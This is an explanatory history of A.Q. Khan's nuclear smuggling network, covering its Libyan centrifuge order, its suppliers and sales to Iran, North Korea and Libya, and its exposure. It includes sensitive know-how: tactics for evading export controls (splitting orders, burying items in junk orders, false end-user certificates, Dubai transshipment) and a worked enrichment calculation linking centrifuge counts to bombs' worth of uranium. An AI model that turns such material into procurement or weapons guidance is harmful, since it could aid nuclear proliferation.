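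The early sales drew on Pakistani stock. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) describes one of them, based on the account of Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai with family and business ties in Malaysia. Tahir said that around 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir had them transferred in Dubai to an Iranian merchant ship, and the buyers paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

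Libya began in 1997 by buying 20 complete P-1 centrifuges, which were retired or surplus stock from Pakistan, and parts for 200 more. Workshops outside Pakistan made at least some of those parts, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. Libya then ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. Each contains about 100 different components, so the order came to roughly a million parts, far more than Khan could take from KRL's stock. He also lost his post at KRL in March 2001, early in the project. According to Albright and Hinderstein's *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006), the network decided to make the P-2 machines and related equipment outside Pakistan. From then on, most of what it sold never passed through Pakistan.

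### Who did what

Khan made the deals and provided the designs, while Tahir organised the work and paid for it. Tahir ran SMB Group, a family computer business, and had got to know Khan in the 1980s while selling air-conditioning equipment to KRL. He went with Khan to meetings with the Libyans, hired workshops and forwarded their products from Dubai.

The Tinners, a Swiss family, provided much of the technical supervision. Friedrich Tinner, a mechanical engineer, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tahir said Friedrich prepared some centrifuge components, including valves, and arranged for European companies to make others. Friedrich's son Urs, who at some point also became a CIA source, supervised production in Malaysia. Another son, Marco, owned a company that imported some of the machine tools.

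Peter Griffin, a British engineer, had supplied Khan for 25 years. According to Tahir, Griffin planned "Machine Shop 1001", a workshop in Libya for making parts the network could not obtain elsewhere. Griffin also set up Gulf Technical Industries (GTI), a Dubai trading company whose name appears on several of the orders. He denied any wrongdoing and said Tahir had forged the documents.

Gotthard Lerch, a German living in Switzerland, acted as a broker. He had worked for Leybold Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum equipment, and Tahir said Lerch was responsible for getting parts from South Africa. Two Turkish companies, Selim Alguadis's Elektronik Kontrol Aletleri and Gunes Jireh's ETI Elektroteknik, imported motors and aluminium castings from Europe, assembled motors and frequency converters, and sent them to Dubai.

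Tahir described the network as loose, with no rigid hierarchy and no head. That description suited him, but the IISS dossier gives a similar account. It counts at least 30 companies and middlemen, some of whom worked with Khan on one deal and without him on the next. *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network* (MacCalman, 2016) links the network to businesses and middlemen in more than 20 countries. The Libyan order was more centralised than these accounts suggest, though, because so much of the money and cargo went through Tahir.

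### One casing, from Singapore to the Mediterranean

The P-2's outer casing, an aluminium tube that encloses the spinning rotor, illustrates how the Libyan order worked. Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German dealer, bought the metal from suppliers and brokers in Europe and Russia. It sold 300 tonnes of round aluminium bars and tubes to the Malaysian company Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE). Many were "preforms", already machined to roughly the right shape.

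The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), Albright's research group in Washington, obtained hundreds of documents about these purchases. ISIS's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) includes a March 2002 complaint in which Bikar asked a Swiss broker for a discount because about 20% of the tubes, originally from a Russian company, were of poor quality. SCOPE had found the faults, and at Urs Tinner's request SCOPE had sent Bikar drawings of 15 tubes. The correspondence looks like an ordinary manufacturing complaint about a bad batch of metal, and the parties made little effort to hide it.

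SCOPE belonged to Scomi Group, a Malaysian oil and gas services company. Tahir had first planned to make the parts in Turkey with Jireh, but in 2001 he took the business to Malaysia. SCOPE set up a factory at Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, with about 30 permanent staff. Urs Tinner became its full-time technical consultant in April 2002 and installed computer-controlled machine tools from Britain and France. The staff used these tools to cut each tube into two casings.

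The contract was worth about 13 million ringgit, or roughly $3.4 million at the time. It covered 14 types of component, which SCOPE sent to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

According to Albright and Hinderstein, workshops generally sent their parts to Dubai with a false end-user certificate, a document that states who will use the goods and for what, and the network then repackaged them for Libya. SCOPE's own papers showed deliveries only to Dubai. One delivery note from August 2002 was addressed to GTI, but Urs Tinner had the goods sent to a different Dubai company. The four main shipments went to a third, Aryash Trading Company.

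The repackaging was not very thorough. When authorities searched the freighter *BBC China* at the Italian port of Taranto in October 2003, they found the parts in wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo. The parts included 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of the centrifuges Libya had ordered if each needed one.

The police list of seized parts covers nine types, totaling 25,442 pieces. *Police*, a February 2004 Fox News report, gives almost the same figure, more than 25,000, for everything SCOPE made under the contract. SCOPE's total output was probably higher, because the police described the seized goods as only part of what it had delivered. Albright and Hinderstein credit SCOPE with 15% of the components destined for Libya. That would be about 150,000 of a million pieces, which is hard to reconcile with the seizure. The percentage makes more sense as a share of part types,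 since SCOPE made 14 of about 100.

Other parts travelled further. The housing for the centrifuge motor was also made from Bikar aluminium from Singapore, but a Swiss company machined it and a Turkish workshop inserted the motor. Equipment for making parts also moved between countries. GTI sent a specialised Spanish-made lathe to South Africa in late 2000 and took it back a year later, and inspectors eventually found it in Libya.

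### The South African piping

The network ordered a complete system of the pipes, pumps and valves that carry UF6 through a cascade from South Africa. At a dinner in Dubai in late 1999, Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer who ran a consulting firm near Johannesburg, whether his company could make "certain pipe work systems". Lerch, an old business friend of Wisser's, was also there. Wisser's firm no longer made piping, but Tahir offered him $1 million to find one that did. Wisser was going through an expensive divorce and was interested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

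Wisser recruited Johan Meyer, who had worked in South Africa's uranium enrichment programme in the 1980s and now owned the engineering company Tradefin. South Africa had given up its nuclear weapons, but its weapons engineers still had their skills and contacts. The drawings from Pakistan were poor and made a pile 18 inches high, which Meyer called "the beast". Wisser lent him an employee, the Swiss engineer Daniel Geiges, to improve the drawings and help supervise the work.

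Over about three years Tradefin built a two-storey steel system for 1,000 centrifuges. It weighed 200 tons, and a South African official valued it at about $33 million, roughly ten times the price of SCOPE's entire contract. In May 2003 two men who said they were Egyptian spent a week inspecting and testing it. Tradefin then took it apart and packed it into 11 shipping containers, in the order the buyer would need to unpack them, but never received shipping instructions.

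### What the export controls missed

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was the main international arrangement for controlling this trade. Its members agree on which nuclear goods need an export licence and on what terms. Membership is voluntary, and each country enforces the rules through its own laws. These controls work best against an order for a whole centrifuge, because there is little doubt what it is for.

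Khan had learned to avoid such orders while buying for Pakistan. Fitzpatrick explains in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (2007) that when European governments tightened their controls in the late 1970s, Pakistan began buying components instead of complete units. It also looked for unfinished products, which the rules did not necessarily cover. KRL sometimes hid a prohibited item in a long order of things it did not want. Arms Control Wonk's *KRL Junk Orders* (2005), which summarises reporting by Hibbs, suggests that the aim was to disguise the item or overwhelm export officials.

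The network spread the Libyan order among many workshops, which made each part harder to recognise. Malaysia's nuclear regulator looked at photographs of the seized SCOPE parts and said they might fit "many possible mechanical device or devices". Its experts could not positively identify the parts as centrifuge components even after the seizure, so a customs officer would have had little chance of recognising them beforehand.

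Malaysia did not belong to the NSG and had no law covering such parts. The Royal Malaysia Police concluded that SCOPE had broken no rules and that its aluminium was not a controlled material. The police account of the aluminium is incomplete, because one of the invoices that ISIS obtained, from June 2002, also lists a stronger aluminium for P-1 rotors, which is on export-control lists and usually needs a licence. Another company near SCOPE made those rotors.

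The Malaysian police also complained that most of the middlemen came from Europe, where governments had accepted stricter rules. The complaint was self-serving but largely true. South Africa and Turkey also belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) but did not enforce their controls adequately. Albright and Hinderstein point out that membership helped the network, because companies in those countries could buy from other members with almost no checks on how they would use the goods. Bringing Malaysia into the group would therefore not have been enough.

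Licensing officials also depended on what exporters and buyers told them. According to Fitzpatrick, two South African members of the network forged orders for German equipment by altering earlier, legitimate orders from an innocent company. The equipment was for Pakistan and also went through Dubai. The Japanese company Mitutoyo falsified export documents for precision measuring machines sold to the network for the Libyan project. But some suppliers had no need to lie. Griffin boasted that his shipments complied with the export controls in force at the time.

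Dubai's free-trade zone made this easier because goods could pass through it with little official scrutiny. A country that licensed an export to Dubai usually could not find out where the goods went next. Most of the equipment that inspectors found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some of it more than once. In May 2004 NSG members agreed to adopt "catch-all" rules, which let a government stop an unlisted item if it might be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. Governments can use these rules to stop ordinary-looking parts, but only if somebody has a reason to be suspicious.

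### How much the workshops knew

SCOPE's staff probably knew very little. Tahir told them the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai, which was plausible for a subsidiary of Scomi. In Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply*, a company representative says that SCOPE simply followed GTI's drawings and could not have known what a part was for. Urs Tinner took back each drawing when the component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets. He also erased the drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

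The police cleared SCOPE's management of knowing about Libya. The investigation was politically awkward, since Scomi's largest shareholder was an investment company owned by the prime minister's son, and Tahir had been a director of that company until early 2003. Still, Albright and Hinderstein also thought SCOPE's owners seemed unaware. Tinner would have had less reason to be so careful with the drawings if everyone at the factory had known what they showed. The evidence does suggest a lack of curiosity at SCOPE, perhaps because the factory had been set up for this customer.

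Tinner's claim of ignorance is harder to accept. His family said in 2004 that he did not know who the customer was or what the goods were for, but he has since said that he falsified some of the centrifuge components.

In South Africa, Meyer admitted he knew he was building part of an enrichment plant, but his lawyer said Meyer did not know which country it was for. Tahir had refused to meet Meyer. Meyer gave the two inspectors written questions, including one about who would receive the system, but nobody answered them. Tahir told Wisser that a refinery in the Emirates needed the pipes. Wisser later said he had found this hard to believe but had not pursued it. Wisser and Geiges also claimed they had thought the system was for a water purification plant. A magistrate found this unconvincing, given Wisser's experience in the nuclear industry.

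*Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006) discusses the journalist Steve Coll's interviews, in which Geiges gave a more candid explanation. He was three years from retirement and thought he would lose his job and part of his pension if he reported the project. Two years into the work, he realised that the customers must be in the Middle East. He then reassured himself by calculating that the plant would produce enough uranium for about one bomb a year, so its owners would need about two centuries to catch up with Israel. Griffin justified helping Pakistan on the more general ground that the world would be safer if every country had a "big stick".

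People generally knew more when their work required them to understand how the plant worked. A machinist making a flange could believe the story about oil equipment, but an engineer designing pipework for UF6 would have known it was false. For jobs like the engineer's, the network relied on people who had known Khan's business for years or who, like Meyer, had nuclear experience and were willing to leave questions unanswered.

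### Easy parts and hard parts

The network could replace many of its people and workshops because it had detailed drawings and manufacturing instructions that it could give to any competent machine shop. Tahir moved the aluminium work from Turkey to Malaysia before production began, and he recommended Urs Tinner for the SCOPE job after Griffin proved unsuitable.

Investigators who found one workshop did not automatically find the others. The authorities who removed five containers from the *BBC China* missed Turkish components on the same ship, and those components went on to Libya. Tradefin's containers stayed in its factory for another eleven months before police seized them. Tahir had told the Malaysian police that Lerch tried and failed to get pipes from South Africa, but the system was finished and packed.

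Tahir was a weak point because he knew so many others in the network. When the Malaysian police questioned him, he named associates in Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and Britain. Moving everything through Dubai also left records. The papers for the Spanish lathe first led investigators to Tradefin.

The network's most serious weakness was that it could not find anyone to make the P-2's rotor, which has to be made very precisely from maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy. Tradefin was supposed to make the rotors but gave up, either because it could not get the steel or because of a dispute over the price. SCOPE did not have the skill. The network also considered Dubai and Turkey before deciding that Libya should make the rotors itself at Machine Shop 1001, although Libya probably did not have enough trained technicians.

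Albright and Hinderstein thought that the network could still have assembled the plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed it. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* also allows that an undiscovered factory may have been making the rotors. But by December 2003, after the network had worked for several years on four continents, no rotors had reached Libya under the order for 10,000 machines. Libya had thousands of casings and other parts but could not build a working P-2 from them.

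## What Iran, North Korea and Libya received, and who turned the network down

Libya's unfinished centrifuge plant was the network's largest sale and is the best documented, because Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003 and let inspectors examine the crated equipment. Iran answered questions more slowly and had to correct its account several times. North Korea denies buying any centrifuges, and no inspector has been able to check.

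The best evidence on Iran and Libya comes from the IAEA director general's reports to its Board of Governors. Both countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which required them to declare their nuclear work, and both had hidden their dealings with Khan. IAEA inspectors compared each government's account with shipping papers, interviews with network members and traces of uranium on the machines.

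The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) defines two phrases in a footnote. A "consistent" statement agrees with everything else the agency knows. A "not inconsistent" statement is weaker, because the agency has too little information to confirm it but nothing credible to contradict it. Much of what follows about the 1980s and early 1990s is only "not inconsistent".

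### Iran

Iran began work on centrifuges in 1985 by searching the technical literature, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). It had tried to buy reactors and fuel technology from several countries, mostly without success, and Iranian officials later said this was why they turned to the black market. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007), the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister on 28 February 1987 about buying centrifuge technology for the government, and the prime minister approved the purchase on 5 March.

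The meeting that led to the sale took place in Dubai. Lewis (2005), in *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network*, cites a Washington Post account that three Iranian officials met a Sri Lankan businessman, Mohamed Farouq, and a German engineer, Heinz Mebus. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Mebus had discussed centrifuge designs with Iran in about 1984 or 1985. But Tahir said his own involvement began ten years later, so he was probably repeating what others told him.

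In January 2005 Iran showed inspectors a single handwritten page that it said recorded the 1987 offer. The IAEA's report on Iran of September 2005 lists what was on it:

- a sample centrifuge in pieces, with drawings and specifications for making more
- drawings and calculations for a "complete plant"
- materials for 2,000 centrifuges
- vacuum and electrical equipment
- equipment for turning uranium gas back into metal and casting it

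The last item goes beyond enrichment, because casting uranium metal is a step in making the core of a bomb.

Iran said it took only a small part of this: components of one or two dismantled centrifuges and the accompanying documents. It bought some other equipment directly from ordinary suppliers. By 2007 the IAEA had interviewed members of the network and examined procurement records, and it found Iran's account of the 1987 centrifuge purchase "consistent", but it still did not know who had written the page.

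Dawn's *Associates of Dr Khan met Iranians in 87* reports that Iran told the IAEA it had turned down the casting equipment in the network's offer. But Iran had a 15-page document on converting UF6 to metal and shaping the metal into hemispheres. According to the IAEA's November 2005 report on Iran, Iran maintained that the network had supplied this document without being asked.

Inter Press Service cites an unnamed source close to the IAEA who said that inspectors found the document while looking through boxes of old files, and that "it literally fell out". If true, this slightly supports Iran's claim, since officials who knew they had something incriminating would probably have removed it first. The IAEA found no sign that Iran had used the instructions.

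It is unclear how much Iran paid. Corera puts the 1987 deal at roughly $3 million. Tahir gave the same figure for a different deal, the two containers of used centrifuges he forwarded in 1994 or 1995. The network may have charged $3 million twice, but it seems at least as likely that one payment has been attributed to both sales. Tahir's version is better supported, because he arranged the later shipment himself and remembered the currency (Emirati dirhams) and the apartment where Khan's side kept the cash. Iran's total would then be between $3 million and $6 million.

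Iran says it had only three researchers working on centrifuges between 1987 and 1993 and did not contact the network during that time. It says the network then made an oral offer to an employee of a company that bought computers for the state planning organisation. The head of that organisation supposedly realised that centrifuges were outside his responsibilities and reported the offer to higher authorities, and it reached the atomic energy organisation. Members of the network told the story differently, and the IAEA could not establish which side had approached the other first.

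Iran also had to revise the dates it gave for its representatives' meetings with the intermediaries. It first declared that they had met in October 1994, but its shipping papers showed parts arriving in January of that year. It then checked one representative's passport and reported two earlier trips, in August and December 1993.

Khan's version doesn't fit the shipping papers either. In *Khan's Story*, he claims that he agreed to send parts after Iranian scientists complained to him in 1994 or 1995 about their lack of progress. When the Washington Post published Khan's account, Lewis (2010) thought there might be "real problems with Khan's credibility", and the shipping papers are clearly more reliable here.

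These deliveries brought Iran components for 500 P-1 centrifuges and a second set of P-1 drawings, apparently identical to the first. The papers record four shipments in 1994 and 1995 but do not detail their contents. In March 2005 the IAEA's deputy director general, Goldschmidt, told the Board that he was still asking about shipments "around 1997" (*Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt (GOV/OR.1119) (Excerpts)*). The agency's 2007 report dates the deliveries to 1994–1996, and a later shipment remains unproven.

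Most of the goods were originally meant for Libya. The Libyans agreed to buy P-1 technology in 1991, but the United Nations imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. The network found another buyer in Iran for equipment that Libya could not collect. Iranian scientists told inspectors that they had seen and received some of it in Dubai. Albright and Hinderstein describe the 500 machines as either retired from Pakistan's programme or made under contract. That is compatible with the IAEA's finding, which concerns who ordered the goods, not who made them.

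Many of the parts were poor. Iran said it held up to ten meetings with the intermediaries between 1996 and 1999 to complain about the quality and get technical questions answered. Iran had no legal recourse, but the network evidently wanted to keep a paying customer. At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, it gave the Iranians a full set of general drawings for the more advanced P-2 machine, free, as compensation for the poor quality of the older machines. Key members of the network confirmed this.

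Iran had given a slightly different account in 2005. It dated the P-2 drawings to 1994 or 1995 and said it had never discussed the P-2 in its later meetings with the network, which is hard to reconcile with a handover at one of those meetings. The date matters because Iran also said that nobody worked on the design until 2002, and for some years the IAEA was not convinced.

The best evidence that the machines came from Pakistan is the uranium dust accidentally left on them, which was harder to falsify than testimony. Inspectors found particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched, at several Iranian sites. The particles did not match anything Iran had declared, and Iran blamed imported components. In May 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA some centrifuge parts to test, and the results supported Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles.

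### North Korea

No comparable investigation exists for North Korea, and Pakistan did not let outsiders question Khan about what he had sent.

Musharraf gave the most specific figure in his memoir, writing that Khan had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges. The transfer is usually dated to around 2000. In 2005, Albright and Hinderstein thought the evidence strongly suggested that North Korea had received designs, "a few sample centrifuges" and lists of possible suppliers.

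Musharraf's figure of two dozen is the better one because he had access to Pakistan's investigation. But he had a reason to keep it low, since a larger transfer would have raised harder questions about the army he commanded. His figure is best treated as a minimum that Pakistan was willing to admit.

North Korea's denial deserves less weight because the country said for years that it had no centrifuge programme, then in 2010 showed visiting American scientists a plant full of centrifuges. The plant does not prove where the design came from, but it does show that the earlier denials of any interest in the technology were false.

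Nobody has established what North Korea paid, but missile technology is still the most likely payment. A list of suppliers may have been worth more to North Korea than the machines, as one had been to Pakistan in 1976. About two dozen centrifuges can serve as models to copy, but they are too few to enrich a useful amount of uranium.

### Libya

Khan approached Libya before he approached Iran. In January 1984, when his plant at Kahuta was just reaching full operation, he met a senior Libyan official, explained what an enrichment programme required and offered to sell the technology. The official decided that Libya did not have the people or the industry for it. Libya had already hired a foreign expert to develop centrifuges, but he left in 1992 without producing one that worked.

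This is the earliest offer on record. Libya was the most cooperative of Khan's customers, but the four-page history it gave inspectors in December 2003 did not mention its contacts with the network during the eleven years before 1995. Libya supplied the details only after members of the network told the IAEA in 2007 about the earlier meetings.

Libya and Khan talked again between late 1989 and January 1991, and this time they reached an agreement. Libya received some P-1 design documents and components, but no complete machines. The IAEA calls Libya's versions of the P-1 and P-2 centrifuges the L-1 and L-2. A scientific committee began to evaluate the drawings in February 1991. The Libyans later said the information was not worth what they had paid, an amount the IAEA did not publish. The embargo then cut off the rest of the order, and the network sold much of it to Iran.

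In 1995 Libya decided to revive its programme and went back to Khan, mainly to get the more advanced L-2 centrifuge. In 1997 it first received 20 assembled centrifuges of the older L-1 type and most of the components for another 200. According to the IAEA's May 2004 report on Libya, at least one casing had been in service in the supplier country until 1987. The report does not name the country, but the IAEA later used parts from Pakistan to trace the contamination on the equipment.

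Two L-2 machines, also carrying traces of highly enriched uranium, followed in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 L-2s and later raised the order to 10,000. The contract included equipment for feeding in the gas and drawing off the product, as well as vacuum systems, piping and electrical drives. The IAEA listed 13 countries in which companies had made or shipped the goods. L-2 parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, and inspectors found them still in unopened boxes a year later.

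Libya received the workshop known as Machine Shop 1001 in late 2001 and put it at Janzour, next to a technical institute. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the workshop was originally meant to make spare and additional centrifuges after the network had delivered the first 10,000. It became more important when the network could not find anyone to produce the rotors. Tahir said that Griffin twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain for courses on operating a lathe. The network also arranged training in welding, power systems and computer-controlled machining in several countries. None of the training covered how to assemble or run a centrifuge.

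Some Libyan engineers travelled to another African country to study supporting equipment for the L-2 plant. They may well have been the two "Egyptians" who inspected Tradefin's piping in South Africa in 2003.

Libya is usually estimated to have paid about $100 million, the top of the range that Clary cites. The lower end, $50 million, looks too small for what Libya ordered. SCOPE's contract and the Tradefin piping alone come to over $36 million, although Tradefin may have received less than the official valuation. The motors, the workshop, the L-1 machines and the network's own profit would have been extra. Libya gave the IAEA a detailed account of its payments, but the agency did not disclose the figures.

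### How many bombs the machines could have supplied

These sales are easier to compare in separative work units. An enrichment plant divides its feed into a small amount of product and a large amount of waste, and the quantity of uranium-235 going in must equal the quantity coming out. This fixes how much natural uranium the plant needs. If natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the product 90% and the waste 0.3%, then:

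feed per kilogram of product = (90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 218 kg

The other 217 kilograms are waste. The separative work depends on a "value function", which gives each material a number according to its share of uranium-235, written x as a fraction:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material approaches purity in either one. It comes to about 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for natural uranium. The work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in. For one kilogram of product:

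(1 × 1.758) + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

A bomb that uses 25 kilograms of this material therefore takes about 4,800 SWU. The table is based on assumed outputs of about 2.5 SWU a year for a P-1 or L-1 and about 5 for a P-2 or L-2.

| Sale or offer | Machines | SWU a year | Bombs' worth of uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered to Iran, 1987 | 2,000 P-1 | 5,000 | about one a year |
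| Delivered to Iran, 1994–96 | parts for 500 P-1 | 1,250 | a quarter of one a year |
| Sent to North Korea, around 2000 | about 24, P-1 and P-2 | 60 to 120 | one every 40 to 80 years |
| Delivered to Libya, 1997 | 20 L-1 and most parts for 200 more | 550 | one every nine years |
| Ordered by Libya from 2000 | 10,000 L-2 | 50,000 | about ten a year |

Albright and Hinderstein give the same results for the 500 machines and for Libya's order, but the figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If a design needed only 15 kilograms per bomb, Libya's plant could supply about 17 bombs a year. If a P-1 delivered only 1 SWU, at the bottom of the range for simple machines, Iran's 500 would have produced enough for a tenth of a bomb a year. All the figures assume that the buyer assembles every machine and none breaks down, which was optimistic given the quality of the parts.

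The sizes of the planned plants also suggest that the network had weapons in mind. The 2,000 machines in the 1987 offer would have made about one bomb's worth of uranium a year, a natural size for a first weapons plant. Tradefin's piping was for 1,000 centrifuges, a tenth of Libya's full order. That many L-2s would also make enough uranium for one bomb a year, a figure Geiges had worked out for himself.

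### Libya's uranium gas

Libya could not have run such a plant for long, because it had very little UF6. Between 1978 and 1981 it had imported about 1,600 tonnes of uranium as ore concentrate, but it had no facility for turning this into gas. It had ordered a uranium conversion plant in the 1980s, but the plant's UF6 equipment never arrived. Libya therefore asked the network for 20 tonnes of UF6.

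Libya received three cylinders of UF6. Two small ones, holding about 25 kilograms each, arrived in September 2000 with the two sample L-2 machines, and a large one holding about 1,600 kilograms arrived in February 2001. UF6 is about two-thirds uranium by weight, and each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium requires 218 kilograms of natural uranium, so the delivery would have yielded roughly 5 kilograms, well short of the amount needed for one bomb. The full 20 tonnes would have yielded about 60 kilograms, but 10,000 L-2s running at full capacity would have used that much gas in about three months.

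Investigators have never agreed on where the UF6 came from. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Khan told him around 2001 that UF6 had been flown from Pakistan to Libya. The police mistakenly described the gas as enriched uranium. The IAEA's August 2004 report on Libya confirms that the large cylinder and one of the small ones held natural uranium, and that the other small one held depleted uranium. An IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that the agency had "uncorroborated information", but no proof, that North Korea might have supplied nuclear material to Libya.

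The IAEA compared the impurities in the gas with samples in historical databases and found no match. By 2008 it had worked out the route the cylinders had taken but still could not confirm their origin. The dispute is mostly about the large cylinder. In May 2004 the IAEA reported that the small ones had come with the sample machines, from the same country, and that officials there had confirmed this. Tahir's account of the large one is second-hand, but he was in a position to hear about it, and the public evidence for North Korea is thinner. If North Korea did supply the gas, it was a supplier to Khan as well as a customer.

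### The bomb design

In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya received documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. It later handed them over in two white plastic shopping bags from Good Looks Tailor, a clothing shop in Islamabad, according to *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004). One bag contained drawings and the other contained instructions for making the bomb and its components. Many of the papers were poor photocopies. The main documents were in English, but a few of the others had Chinese text.

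Experts who examined the papers recognised an implosion weapon, which uses conventional explosives to squeeze a ball of fissile material until it starts a chain reaction. It resembled a bomb China tested in the 1960s. Albright and Hinderstein describe dated, handwritten notes from lectures by named Chinese weapons experts. The note-takers also scorned Munir Ahmad Khan's programme at PAEC, which suggests that they worked for his rival. The network passed the design to Libya about twenty years after Pakistan received it.

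A few important parts of the design were missing. Investigators wondered whether someone had lost them or was holding them back until Libya paid more. Others thought the whole package was a free extra, "the cherry on the sundae" as one official put it, for a customer who had ordered so much enrichment equipment. That would explain why nobody has been able to price it separately.

Libyan scientists said they had never studied the documents seriously and did not know that anything was missing. In May 2004 the IAEA called this "surprising", given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. Inspectors then visited workshops, universities and missile factories and found no sign of weapons work, and in 2008 the agency accepted Libya's claim as "not inconsistent" with its findings. The claim is believable because Libya was years away from having any highly enriched uranium and had no missile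 that could carry the weapon, which weighed about half a tonne.

The design would have been more useful to Iran or North Korea, whose missiles could carry it. Both deny receiving one, and according to the Pakistani government, Khan claimed that the network had given none to Iran. Albright and Hinderstein still suspected that the network routinely offered weapon designs to its customers, and some evidence supports this. The network offered Iran casting equipment in 1987, offered Iraq help with a bomb design in 1990 and gave Libya the documents in the shopping bags. The IAEA also found that members of the network themselves had more recent weapons documents. But Libya remains the only customer known to have received a bomb design.

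### Offers that found no buyer

Iraq's refusal of Khan's offer is the best documented after Libya's in 1984. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and was under a United Nations embargo when an intermediary, who apparently called himself Malik, contacted its intelligence service. He said Khan could help Iraq produce centrifuges and design a weapon. Iran Watch's *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* describes a one-page intelligence memo about the meeting, dated 6 October 1990. The memo was among papers at the farm of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, that came to light after Kamel defected in 1995.

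Iraqi nuclear officials suspected a sting because Pakistan was an American ally, but they still asked for a sample of what Khan could provide. They later told United Nations inspectors that they had received nothing, and the war over Kuwait began about three months after the memo. Some people questioned whether the papers from the farm were authentic. Since Iraqi officials themselves discussed the offer with inspectors, somebody very probably did approach them. It is less certain that "Malik" spoke for Khan, although his offer closely resembles what the network sold elsewhere.

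Like any buyer of stolen secrets, the Iraqis could not check the seller's identity without exposing themselves, and they had reason to suspect an offer that seemed too good. Iran had dealt with this problem in 1987 by starting with a few sample parts and drawings. Libya took 20 finished centrifuges, and later two sample L-2s, before it placed its large order.

The evidence on other countries is much thinner. Albright and Hinderstein write that Egypt "is believed to have turned down" an offer of help. Pakistani investigators reportedly found that Khan's middlemen had approached Syria but never supplied anything. A Washington Post report of January 2004 also said that Syria had not accepted, though Albright and Hinderstein thought the case still needed scrutiny. They list Saudi Arabia only as a country that may have received an offer. Khan visited 18 countries between 1997 and 2003, which led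 to much speculation about possible clients, but the visits alone are weak evidence of what he discussed there.

### Whether al-Qaeda was a customer

Khan also visited Afghanistan in those years, when al-Qaeda was based there. Albright and Hinderstein report suspicions that he or his associates offered nuclear help to al-Qaeda or other terrorist groups in the country, but they do not identify a meeting, an item or a payment. The evidence for a sale to al-Qaeda is therefore weaker than the evidence for an offer to Syria, which at least includes reported findings by Pakistani investigators.

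People sometimes confuse this suspicion with a separate meeting in Afghanistan in August 2001 between Osama bin Laden and two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed. Pakistan detained both men that autumn. They had worked for PAEC, not for Khan, and had gone to Afghanistan through a charity Mahmood had founded. There is no public evidence that they were acting for Khan's network or had any of its goods to sell. Their visit does show that al-Qaeda was interested in nuclear weapons and could find Pakistani scientists willing to talk.

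Most of what the network sold would have been of little use to a terrorist group. A group hiding in Afghanistan could not easily have run 2,000 centrifuges for a year, even if it had obtained the gas to feed them. The bomb design was the exception. One weapons expert told Warrick and Slevin that terrorists might want such a relatively simple device because "you could drive it away in a pickup truck". Terrorists would still have needed highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the network is not known to have sold either.

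Every confirmed customer of the network was a state, although for North Korea the confirmation comes only from Khan and the Pakistani government.

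## How the network was watched, exposed and shut down

Western governments knew a great deal about Khan long before they stopped him. Dutch officials suspected him by the autumn of 1975, and American agencies were intercepting his suppliers' messages in the 1980s. By 2000 the CIA and Britain's MI6 knew that he was selling to Libya, but the network survived until the winter of 2003–04. Governments' reasons for holding back changed over time, and some were much better than others.

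### A lower priority than Afghanistan

Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said thirty years afterwards that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan because it wanted to follow him. In *Fallout*, as summarised by Washingtonian (2011), the journalists Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz say the CIA had evidence against Khan from 1975, did nothing with it for decades and persuaded allied governments not to press charges. Corera instead reports a suspicion that Dutch security agencies and the CIA were both watching Khan but never thought it worth stopping him, because few people believed that a developing country could master enrichment.

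Lubbers was in a position to know about a request, though his story also excuses the Dutch. The Dutch had little to charge Khan with in 1975, since Veerman made no specific accusation until the following September. Dutch judges convicted Khan in 1983, but the verdict was overturned on appeal because of the faulty summons, and prosecutors never brought the case again. Even a valid conviction would mainly have kept him out of Europe, because Pakistan would not have handed over the man building its bomb.

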